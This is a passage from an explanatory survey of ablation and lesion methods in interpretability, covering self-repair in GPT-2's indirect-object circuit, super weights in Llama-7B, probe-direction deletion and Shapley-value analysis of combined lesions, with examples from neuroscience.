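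Measuring only accuracy can also hide a lesion's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying problems right and none of a set of simple additions, so no lesion could lower its accuracy on the additions. On the copying problems, a lesion can make the model much less confident without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. In the intact model, this probability was typically about 44 per cent on the copying task. Removing one of the five most important heads reduced it, on average, to about 29 per cent, which can easily still be the highest probability of any word.

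Huang chose those five heads using half of the copying problems and measured their effects on the other half, so that luck in the selection couldn't inflate the result. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five. The second control was needed because four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where any damage might have large effects. The average loss of log-probability was 0.412 for the chosen heads, 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the sets from the same layers. None of the 2,000 control sets caused as large a loss as the chosen heads.

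Removing the chosen heads clearly affects copying, but it is doubtful whether they are specialised for it. Removing them also lowered the probability of the correct answers to the addition problems. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but about 8 per cent of random sets showed at least as large a difference. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 problems per task. In that run the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test. An addition task that the model always fails is perhaps not the best comparison, since a lesion there can only change the probabilities of answers the model wasn't going to give. A second task that the model can do would have been more informative.

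Huang also used only zero ablation, and says that some of the effect may come from the unfamiliar state it creates. The matched controls reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the five heads might have larger constants than the control heads.

### Deleting a direction

Instead of ablating a whole component, researchers sometimes try to remove a single piece of information from the residual stream. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property of the input from the model's internal state. A linear probe does this by measuring how far the state *h* extends in some direction *w*. The researchers then delete that direction,

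*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

where *w* has length 1, and see whether the model can still do its task. They usually take a large drop in performance to mean that the model needed the information, and no drop to mean that it didn't.

Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), another preprint, tested this by training a new probe after the deletion. It used small models trained to track a property of a sequence as they read it, such as the depth of nested brackets or whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (parity). In a transformer trained on brackets, the new probe was 100 per cent accurate, as the old one was. In a model trained on parity, accuracy went from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent.

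Deleting the direction a probe uses can leave the information in place, because a model can store the same information more than once. Suppose the internal state consists of two numbers that both equal *y*, the property of interest. If the probe uses the first number, deleting its direction leaves the state (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. Performance will collapse if the later layers use the first number and stay the same if they use the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needed it.

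Jiang's corrected procedure uses a method from earlier work called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a probe and delete its direction.
2. Fit a new probe to what remains, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
3. Delete all the directions found in this way from the running model, and measure its performance.
4. Delete the same number of random directions, and compare.

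On parity and a task that involved combining permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set removed between 78 and 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, compared with less than 4 per cent for random directions. On the bracket task, the procedure always reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and deleting that many random directions was also very damaging. Deleting 32 directions removed 83 per cent of the transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 4 per cent for random ones.

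The corrected test is better, but some of its results have the same weakness as the old ones. For one type of model trained on parity, a new probe was still 86 per cent accurate after 100 deletions, even though the model had lost nearly all its ability. By Jiang's own reasoning, this can't show that the model depended on the information, because much of it was still there. The strongest evidence comes from Mamba-2, another type of model, where about 66 deletions brought the probe down to chance on parity. The model then lost 97 per cent of its accuracy above chance, while random deletions did not reduce its accuracy.

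Even a successful deletion may leave information that the model can use. In one of the trained models, no linear probe could read parity from the layer after 23 deletions, but the model still performed the task perfectly well. The information presumably survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, which Jiang acknowledges as a limit of the method. In larger models already trained on ordinary text, only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

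### Parts that everything depends on

Random controls can show that a part is unusually important, but not that it has anything to do with the task, because some parts of a language model are unusually important for almost every task. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight to zero, out of about 7 billion, ruined Llama-7B. They measured the model's accuracy on several standard tests and its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text.

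| What they removed | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| The one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

Super weights like the one in Llama-7B have also been found in other models, never more than six in one model. All were in MLP layers, mostly early ones. In Llama-7B, the super weight helps to create a huge value in the residual stream. This value keeps the same position and size through the remaining layers, whatever the prompt.

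The nearest equivalent in the garage door is the power supply. Someone who tested only one task could mistake such a part for a specialised one. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. A researcher who had tried only prompts of this kind might have concluded that the weight was specialised for opposites. Tests on unrelated tasks would correct that mistake, because the model fails those too.

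Comparing zero and mean ablation could also help identify such parts. If a part works only by supplying a constant, zeroing it should do great damage, but replacing it with its mean should do very little. Yu and colleagues ran something close to this test when they removed the super weight and put the huge value back by hand. Average accuracy rose to 50.1 per cent, only about two fifths of the way back to normal. The super weight must therefore do more than act as a "power supply".

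In the preprint *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' removals in five models, using the published positions, and all five collapsed. In Mistral-7B, removing one weight lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about what guessing would give. They then removed the two largest weights of the relevant kind from each of five other models and found no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, because Yu and colleagues had identified super weights by the huge values they produce inside the model, not by their own size. Yu and colleagues had also shown that a model can lose thousands of very large weights with little harm. The five other models may have super weights that nobody has looked for in the right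 way.

Larger parts can have a similar role. Some language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the whole model depends heavily on a very small number of these sub-networks. It calls them "super experts", though they needn't specialize in anything.

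## Why can a language model keep working after an important part is removed?

Removing one super weight ruins Llama-7B at almost everything. Other parts normally account for most of a model's performance on a task, yet the model performs nearly as well without them. A language model can compensate for an ablation within a single run, whereas animals usually need hours or days. Researchers call this self-repair, and it means that a small deficit is weak evidence that a part was unimportant.

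### The indirect object circuit

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Researchers usually score the model by its logit margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average margin of 2.57 for the intact model.

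Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads. Heads in the earlier layers detect that "John" has occurred twice and pass this information to the end of the sentence. Three kinds of head in the last few layers then act on the answer:

- Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Three of them do most of this work.
- Backup name-mover heads, of which there are eight, also attend to "Mary" but add little in the intact model.
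- Negative name-mover heads, of which there are two, attend to "Mary" and lower its logit.

Gong and colleagues measured how much each group adds directly to the margin before and after setting the outputs of the three main name-movers to zero.

| Heads | Intact model | Main name-movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name-movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
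| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads don't add up to the whole margin because other parts of the model contribute too.)

The main name-movers supplied nearly the whole margin, so removing them would have cut it almost to zero if nothing else had changed. It fell by only 0.28. The backups tripled their contribution, which offset about 1.1 of the loss. The other heads, including the two negative ones, offset slightly more because, as a group, they went from reducing the margin to increasing it.

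Removing the eight backup heads but keeping the main ones lowered the margin by only 0.30. Each group looks dispensable as long as the other is there, like either kidney in Cummins's example. When Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads, the margin fell by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a larger language model. When they ablated one layer, later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. The name is a little misleading, because whatever compensates was already in the model, with the same weights, before the ablation.

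Rushing and Nanda (2024) then looked for the causes of self-repair. They concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced part of it to renormalisation and part to a few neurons in late MLP layers that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call Rushing and Nanda's study the most systematic so far.

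Renormalisation happens because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before it calculates the logits. Suppose that one head adds 3 to a score, everything else adds 2, and the model divides by 5, which gives 1. Without the head, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4, if the model still divided by 5. But removing the head may also make the residual stream smaller. If the model now divides by 4, the score is 0.5, so it falls by 0.5 instead of 0.6, although no other component has changed what it does.

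Renormalisation seems to be a minor cause in the cases researchers have checked. Gong and colleagues recorded the divisors from the intact model and reused them after the ablation, so that renormalisation could not contribute. The effect of ablating a known backup still grew about 80 per cent as much as it had when the divisors could change. In four other models, on a different task, Ahmad and colleagues found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined.

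### Finding backups by removing the main part first

Testing parts one at a time will usually miss a backup, because it matters only after something else has failed. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, is to remove the main part first. It has four steps:

1. Ablate a candidate in the intact model, and measure how much the logits change.
2. Restore it, and ablate the main set of heads.
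3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure how much the logits change again.
4. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 3.

The difference is the candidate's score. As a formula, for a candidate *u* and a main set *S*,

growth(*u*) = *V*(*u*, with *S* removed) − *V*(*u*, with *S* present)

where *V* is the variance of the changes in the logits, averaged over prompts. In calculating the variance, each token counts in proportion to the probability that the intact model gave it. Changes to very unlikely tokens therefore count for little, and a change that raises every logit equally counts for nothing. A head that was always important gets no credit for that, because the subtraction removes it.

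Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup and an irrelevant part can look identical in the intact model. Their proof is a small example. Let *q* be 1 while the main set is present and 0 once it is gone. Two candidates, *b* and *n*, are both active at a value of 1, and ablating either sets it to 0. The model sends a signal of strength

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

to its output, and *n* has no influence on it. While *q* is 1, the strength is 1 whatever value *b* has. Ablating *b* changes nothing, and neither does ablating *n*. A slight change to either one also has no effect. So any score based only on a part's activity, the model's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it must rate the two equally. Once *q* is 0, the strength is just *b*. Now ablating *b* destroys the signal, while ablating *n* still does nothing.

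A garage door opener with a backup battery behaves in the same way. If a technician removes the battery while the mains supply is on, the door opens as usual, just as it would if he had peeled off a sticker. Removing the battery makes a difference only when the mains supply is off.

The proof applies to measurements of one part at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model from how the parts are connected or how their activity varies together.

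### How well does the method work?

Gong and colleagues used several methods to rank the 141 heads other than the main three, looking for the eight known backups in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model. The best standard importance measure for the intact model, which uses gradients to estimate each head's effect, scored 0.665.

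The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the backups in GPT-2 small are not especially hard to find. Gong and colleagues also ranked the heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the main name-movers. This requires no ablation and scored 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name scored 0.96, although only someone who already knew what name-movers do would think to try it. Scores that treat each head in isolation miss the backups, as we would expect from the proof, but scores that use relations between heads can find them.

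The top of the list can also be unreliable despite a high ROC-AUC. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups. To test whether these eight heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the main name-movers and held the eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads and 0.57 for the known backups. Holding eight heads chosen by the gradient score, none of them a known backup, lowered it by 1.36. Much of the repair evidently comes from heads that nobody has labelled as backups.

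The ranking depends on which heads count as the main set. Out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. When the method started from these sets, it found the backups slightly less well than guessing would, with an average score of 0.40. This is good evidence that the method detects something specific to the name-movers, rather than just heads that matter more whenever the model is damaged.

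Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The growth scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests with different main sets and prompts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers used the method to choose ten heads to remove along with four main ones. Removing these ten always did more damage than removing ten random heads, but heads chosen using the gradient score from the intact model did about as much damage on average. Someone must also identify the main set before the method can be used.

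### Heads that make the task worse

The two negative heads are harder to explain than the backups. They lower the logit of the correct name, so removing them improves the model's performance on the task. A researcher who knew only this might conclude that the heads were faulty, or that their function was to suppress names.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary text. They found that the head lowers a word's logit when earlier layers are already predicting the word and it has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the text is "All's fair in love and", and the earlier layers favour "love" because it appeared recently. The head uses this prediction to attend to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

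Suppressing copies is useful because a language model easily becomes too confident that a recent word will come up again. In the indirect object task, however, the correct answer is a name from earlier in the sentence, so suppressing copies makes the model's predictions worse. McDougall and colleagues calculated that copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Although nearly a quarter remains unexplained, this is an unusually complete account of what one part of a language model does. They could hardly have reached it from the indirect object task alone, where the only visible result of removing the head is that the model improves.

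Copy suppression also produces some of the self-repair. When the name-movers are gone, the earlier layers no longer predict "Mary" so strongly, and the negative head has less to suppress. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites a more direct test by McDougall and colleagues, who replaced the name-movers' contribution to the head's input with a neutral value. The head then attended about equally to the two names. So the margin recovers after an ablation partly because the negative head subtracts less, even though no other head has taken over the name-movers' work. Gregory's warning about the radio applies here.

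### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in most cases of apparent compensation, the parts that seem to make up for an ablation were already working against the removed part, and the ablation only releases them.

They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model had to judge whether a statement was true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin is the average logit of the right verdict minus that of the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the difference between true and false statements.

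Instead of just deleting the core's signal, they varied its strength. Let *m* be the midpoint between the core neuron's values on the two partner statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then gives a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, and a dose of −1 sets it to the value from the partner statement.

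Suppose a core neuron outputs 6 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and 2 on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Its signal is the output's difference from the midpoint, 4, and the dose is the multiple of the original signal that remains after the output is replaced. Replacing the output with 4 is a dose of 0 for both statements. Replacing it with 0 is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and a dose of +2 for the false statement, which doubles the signal without reversing it. Someone who zeroed this neuron and averaged the results over both statements would therefore be combining opposite interventions.

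Mean ablation is safer on this view because the mean is usually near the midpoint, but its dose also varies. For one of GPT-2 small's main name-mover heads, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contribution of other parts, further on in the model, at each dose. A part's contribution is the amount of margin the model loses when the part takes the value it would have on the partner statement. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

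contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the part responds to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the contributions are:

| Dose | Core signal | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | −1 |
| 0 | absent | 1 |
| −1 | reversed | 3 |

This part always adds 1 to the margin and subtracts twice whatever signal the core sends. It therefore lowers the margin by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the core's signal is gone. A researcher who compared only these two conditions would probably conclude, wrongly, that the part had changed how it works to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight, and one with a positive γ a relay.

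The researchers tested 81 "directions", which are single neurons or similarly small pieces of a layer's output. γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had picked directions whose output clearly promoted or suppressed words connected with truth or falsehood, so the proportion may be quite different elsewhere in the models.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and using it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was about 9 per cent of the range over which a direction's contribution varied. Joining the measured points on either side predicted the new values better, so the true response is slightly curved. The response levels off past a dose of −1, and they claim the rule only for doses between −1 and 1. They also note that they studied only one task,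 and only the word in which the model gives its verdict.

How strongly a direction responded could be partly predicted from the weights, without running the model. The rank correlation between |γ| and how well a direction's input weights matched the core's output was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues take this as a sign that the response is built in. It probably is, but a part that switched on only in an emergency would also need input from the core to detect the emergency, so the correlation doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

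### Do the two accounts conflict?

Conditional co-ablation and the dose account are less opposed than the terms "backup" and "counterweight" suggest. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof fits the dose formula with own = 1 and γ = −1, so it contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and 1 at a dose of 0. It differs from a part that opposes the core only in that its contribution in the intact model is zero rather than negative.

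The two groups could still disagree about whether compensating parts respond in proportion to the loss or switch on at some point. Gong and colleagues' own data support Ahmad and colleagues' view that the response is proportional. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name-movers' output in four equal steps, the size of the backups' output rose from its normal value of 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and finally 1.150. These increases are almost equal, with no sign of a switch. But the figures are averages over heads and prompts, and heads that switched on at different points could produce an equally straight average. Ahmad and colleagues' lines are also based on averages, over hundreds of statements.

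The two methods also pick out different parts. The growth score compares the sizes of two effects and ignores their direction. If the score used only the margin, the part with own = 1 and γ = −2 would get a growth of zero, because its contribution changes from −1 to 1 without changing size. A negative head whose suppression fades would get a negative score and rank near the bottom. Conditional co-ablation is therefore good at finding heads that do more after the damage, but it tends to overlook heads that help by opposing less. In GPT-2 small, heads other than the known backups made up for about half of the loss, so the omission could be serious.

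Ahmad and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that self-repair has a single explanation. They tested their rule on the indirect object circuit by varying the signal in two of the main name-movers. Ten heads from the published circuit were in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head, was the strongest, with a γ of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next. The other negative head had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled head 7.

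The remaining two heads, both known backups, hardly responded. Gong and colleagues use one of them, head 6 in layer 10, to illustrate recruitment, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the three main name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues left one of those three intact, but it is in the same layer as head 6 and so can't influence it. The results may differ because the two groups measured a head's contribution differently, or because zeroing removes the constant part of the name-movers' output along with the information about names.

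Gupta and colleagues' results make a single explanation harder to accept, because they measured the sources of repair separately. They used the indirect object task and removed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit. The margin lost is then

harm = contribution removed − suppression released − change in other parts − renormalisation

When they removed ten such heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, 97% of the lost margin came back. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 32 percentage points of this recovery and other heads and MLP layers for 51, which leaves about 14 for renormalisation. In two models from the Pythia family, copy suppression contributed almost nothing to the repair, and other attention heads accounted for nearly all of it.

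They also blocked the removed heads' output from reaching particular later heads, while the rest of the model still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as they do after a full ablation, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backups therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the model rather than directly to the missing signal. This doesn't refute the dose formula, because their total response might still follow a straight line. But "an opposition that the ablation releases" describes the copy-suppression heads well but not the backups, which as a group help the right answer even in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that self-repair has several causes still looks right.

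### Larger models repair less

The amount of self-repair also varies from model to model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They removed or weakened heads in each model, adjusting the ablations so that the direct contribution lost was about 0.8 logits.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 |
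| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after the damage than before it, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what the heads had contributed. One reason is that the largest model has less suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads lower the margin by only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model. The largest model's backups still compensate to some extent, since preventing them from responding lowered the margin by a further 0.30.

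Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models tend to overshoot, favouring the right name too strongly in the middle layers and correcting this later, while larger models need less correction. In the four smaller models, the right name's margin over the other name rises above its final value partway through the layers and then falls. The explanation is plausible but untested, and the overshoot disappears when they compare the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead.

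So for this task, the deficit after an ablation reflects a head's direct contribution much more accurately in the larger Pythia models than in the smaller ones. If GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, follows the same pattern, single ablations may have made many of its heads look less important than they are.

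## Can removing parts in combination show what single removals miss?

Removing one part at a time was misleading about both the backups in GPT-2 small and Sprague's cats. Conditional co-ablation helps with backups, but someone has to choose which parts to remove first. A more general approach is to remove parts in every combination and work out each part's contribution from all the results.

### Two hands

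The simplest case has two parts and a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of lifting a cup, which a person can do with either hand. Opening a jar usually takes both hands. A plaster cast on one arm acts as a temporary lesion.

| Hands free | Lifting a cup | Opening a jar |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
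| Left only | 1 | 0 |
| Right only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The lesion effect of each hand is 0 for the cup, because the other hand can do the job, and 1 for the jar, because the job takes both hands. The two effects add up to 0 for the cup, as if neither hand contributed, and to 2 for the jar, although there is only one success to explain.

Game theory offers a way to divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should share what they earn together when some are worth more in certain combinations than in others. Under his solution, each member's share, now called the Shapley value, is the change in earnings when that member joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

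With the cup, the first hand to become free adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each hand comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. With the jar, the first hand adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again has a value of ½. For *n* parts, the formula is

γ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(parts before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(parts before *i*)]

where *v* is the score when only the listed parts are working and the sum covers all *n*! orders. An idle part always gets 0. The values of all the parts add up to the score of the intact system minus its score when nothing works.

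The Shapley value therefore distinguishes a hand from an idle part, which the single lesions failed to do for the cup. But it is ½ for both tasks, so it doesn't show whether the hands can replace each other or need each other. For that, a researcher can calculate the interaction term:

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(left only) − *v*(right only) + *v*(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the cup and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the jar. An interaction of 0 means each hand adds the same amount whether or not the other is free. The growth score in conditional co-ablation uses the same comparison with the sign reversed, but it measures changes in logits.

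In a larger system, the interaction between two parts also depends on which other parts are working. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, average the interaction over the possible combinations of other working parts. They take the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single part, and subtract the Shapley value that each member has when the other is missing.

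### From the cat's brain to game theory

Neuroscientists came to these methods partly because of the Sprague effect. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models of how animals orient towards things that reproduced such paradoxical results, and used the models to show why single and double dissociations are unreliable. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), they then simulated damage to the network that links the thalamus and the cortex, and tried every kind of inference that researchers had used to get from lesions to functions. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

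They could still work out reliably from lesion effects which structures contributed to what in a simple network that reproduced the loss and recovery of orienting. Their method was more formal and also required knowledge of the connections, which researchers have only in part for real brains.

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, argued that studying even simple neural systems requires lesioning parts in combination. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats the parts of a nervous system as players in a cooperative game and performance on a task as their payoff. They tried it on a model of the circuit that makes a lamprey swim and on experiments in which researchers had temporarily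 cooled parts of cats' brains.

### A network that froze

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, the study of the small network that played Space Invaders, contains the fullest comparison of single and combined lesions. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by altering candidates at random and keeping the best players, so nobody designed its wiring. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons received a compressed summary of two frames of the game, and six corresponded to the possible actions, including doing nothing.

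Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed each neuron and each connection on its own, and had the damaged network play 512 rounds of 16 games. Then they drew 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, and estimated the Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. The results differed most for these parts:

| Part | Removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Input neurons −1 and −9 | most harmful neurons to remove | well below that of neuron 0 |
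| Neuron 0 ("do nothing") | almost no effect | highest of any neuron |
| Loop from neuron 0 to itself | most harmful connection to cut | highest of any connection |
| Connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 | almost no effect | large and negative |

The connection from input neuron −4 excites neuron 0, and the loop inhibits it. If the loop is cut, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the network keeps selecting the "do nothing" action while the aliens shoot at it. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation, and the network plays properly again. Cutting only that connection makes little difference, because the loop was already keeping neuron 0's activity low. Silencing neuron 0 entirely is also harmless, because it removes the loop and the excitation together.

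This is a paradoxical lesion effect like Sprague's, in a network with no plasticity. Scoring normal play as 1 and freezing as 0 shows where the negative value comes from:

| Loop | Connection from −4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 1 |
| intact | cut | 1 |
| cut | intact | 0 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Suppose we start with both the loop and the connection cut, then restore them one at a time. Restoring the connection first lowers the score by 1, and restoring the loop then raises it by 1. If we restore the loop first, neither step changes the score. Averaging over the two orders gives the loop a Shapley value of ½ and the connection a value of −½. The garage door's spring and locking bolt would give the same table, with the spring in place of the loop.

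The interaction term is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as for the two hands and the jar. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a strong positive interaction between the two real connections, which they called "net-synergy". The word is misleading here because, in the simplified table, the network plays just as well without the pair as with it. The interaction is positive only because the connection does harm when the loop is missing. An interaction term has to be read together with the Shapley values, which are both positive for the hands but have opposite signs for the loop and the connection.

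Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased results. Single lesions did miss the relation between the two connections, but calling their ranking biased assumes that the Shapley value is the correct measure of a part's contribution. Single lesions and Shapley values measure somewhat different things. When the 51 connections are restored in random order, a given connection comes last in only one of every 51 orders. The ordinary lesion effect, measured in an otherwise intact network, therefore has a weight of only about 2 per cent in the connection's Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to effects measured in networks that have already lost other connections, often most of them, and that may behave in ways the intact network never does.

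Fakhar and Hilgetag say that a part with a value of −80 prevents the network, on average, from scoring about 23 per cent more. Removing such a part need not improve the intact network, however. Removing the connection from neuron −4 did not, because evolution had already added a loop that cancelled the harm. They attribute neuron 0's value, the highest of any neuron, to its loop, but silencing the neuron removes the excitation as well as the loop, so the reason for the high value is unclear.

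### Sampling the combinations

Each part is either working or not, so *n* parts have 2*ⁿ* combinations. Ten parts have 1,024, which is manageable, but the number soon becomes too large to test every combination. The network's 19 neurons have 524,288, its 51 connections have more than two quadrillion, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³.

The usual solution is to draw some orders at random. The researcher starts with nothing working, restores the parts in the chosen order, and records how much the score changes each time. Averaging over *m* orders gives an estimate of each Shapley value, with a standard error of

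σ / √*m*

where σ is the standard deviation of the part's contribution from one order to another. If a part adds 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half, σ is 0.5. The standard error is then 0.05 after 100 orders and about 0.016 after 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The formula doesn't contain *n*, so sampling can work for quite large systems, although each order takes longer when there are more parts to restore. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, note that earlier work had analysed networks of up to 100 elements. Sampling is also good at finding backups. A part that matters only when three others are missing shows its effect in a quarter of random orders, those in which it is restored before all three.

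Pairs take more computation, because each interaction requires several Shapley values. Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the number of orders from 1,000 to 100 for the pairs and kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they admit was arbitrary. The interaction between the loop and the connection from neuron −4 is credible because they also traced how it arose, but the weaker interactions on their list are much less certain.

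### Stroke patients

A researcher who studies patients can't draw combinations at random, because strokes determine which ones occur. Zavaglia and colleagues tried the method on 148 people with recent strokes. They measured severity on a standard stroke scale, on which these patients scored between 0 and 21. They divided each hemisphere into eight regions and counted a region as damaged if it had lost more than a certain share of its tissue. Eight regions allow 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions, and the patients had 37 of them in the left hemisphere and 40 in the right.

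A program trained on the patients' scores had to predict the rest, about 85 per cent of each table. Zavaglia and colleagues tested it on patients left out of the training. Its prediction was within three points of the true score for 54 per cent of those with left-sided damage and 53 per cent of those with right-sided damage, compared with 36 and 34 per cent expected by chance.

Kaufman and colleagues had argued that such errors matter less than one might expect, because a Shapley value averages many predictions and their errors tend to cancel. That is true if the predictions are unbiased, but there is little reason to expect them to be unbiased here. Suppose that either of two regions is enough for some ability, and that no patient in the sample has lost both. Everyone with damage to one of them is normal, so the program has no evidence that losing both would destroy the ability. It would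 probably treat the two regions as unimportant, as a study of single lesions would.

The results for stroke patients also depended heavily on whether the researchers trained the program with the exact percentage of each region that a patient had lost or just the labels "damaged" and "intact". The two resulting rankings of the eight regions did not agree, with correlations of −0.21 for the left hemisphere and −0.05 for the right. With another version of the program, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.46. Sampling 100 random orders instead of using the full table gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.95. More orders would therefore not have helped much, but more patients with unusual combinations of damage might have. Zavaglia and colleagues recommend limiting the standard method to about ten regions.

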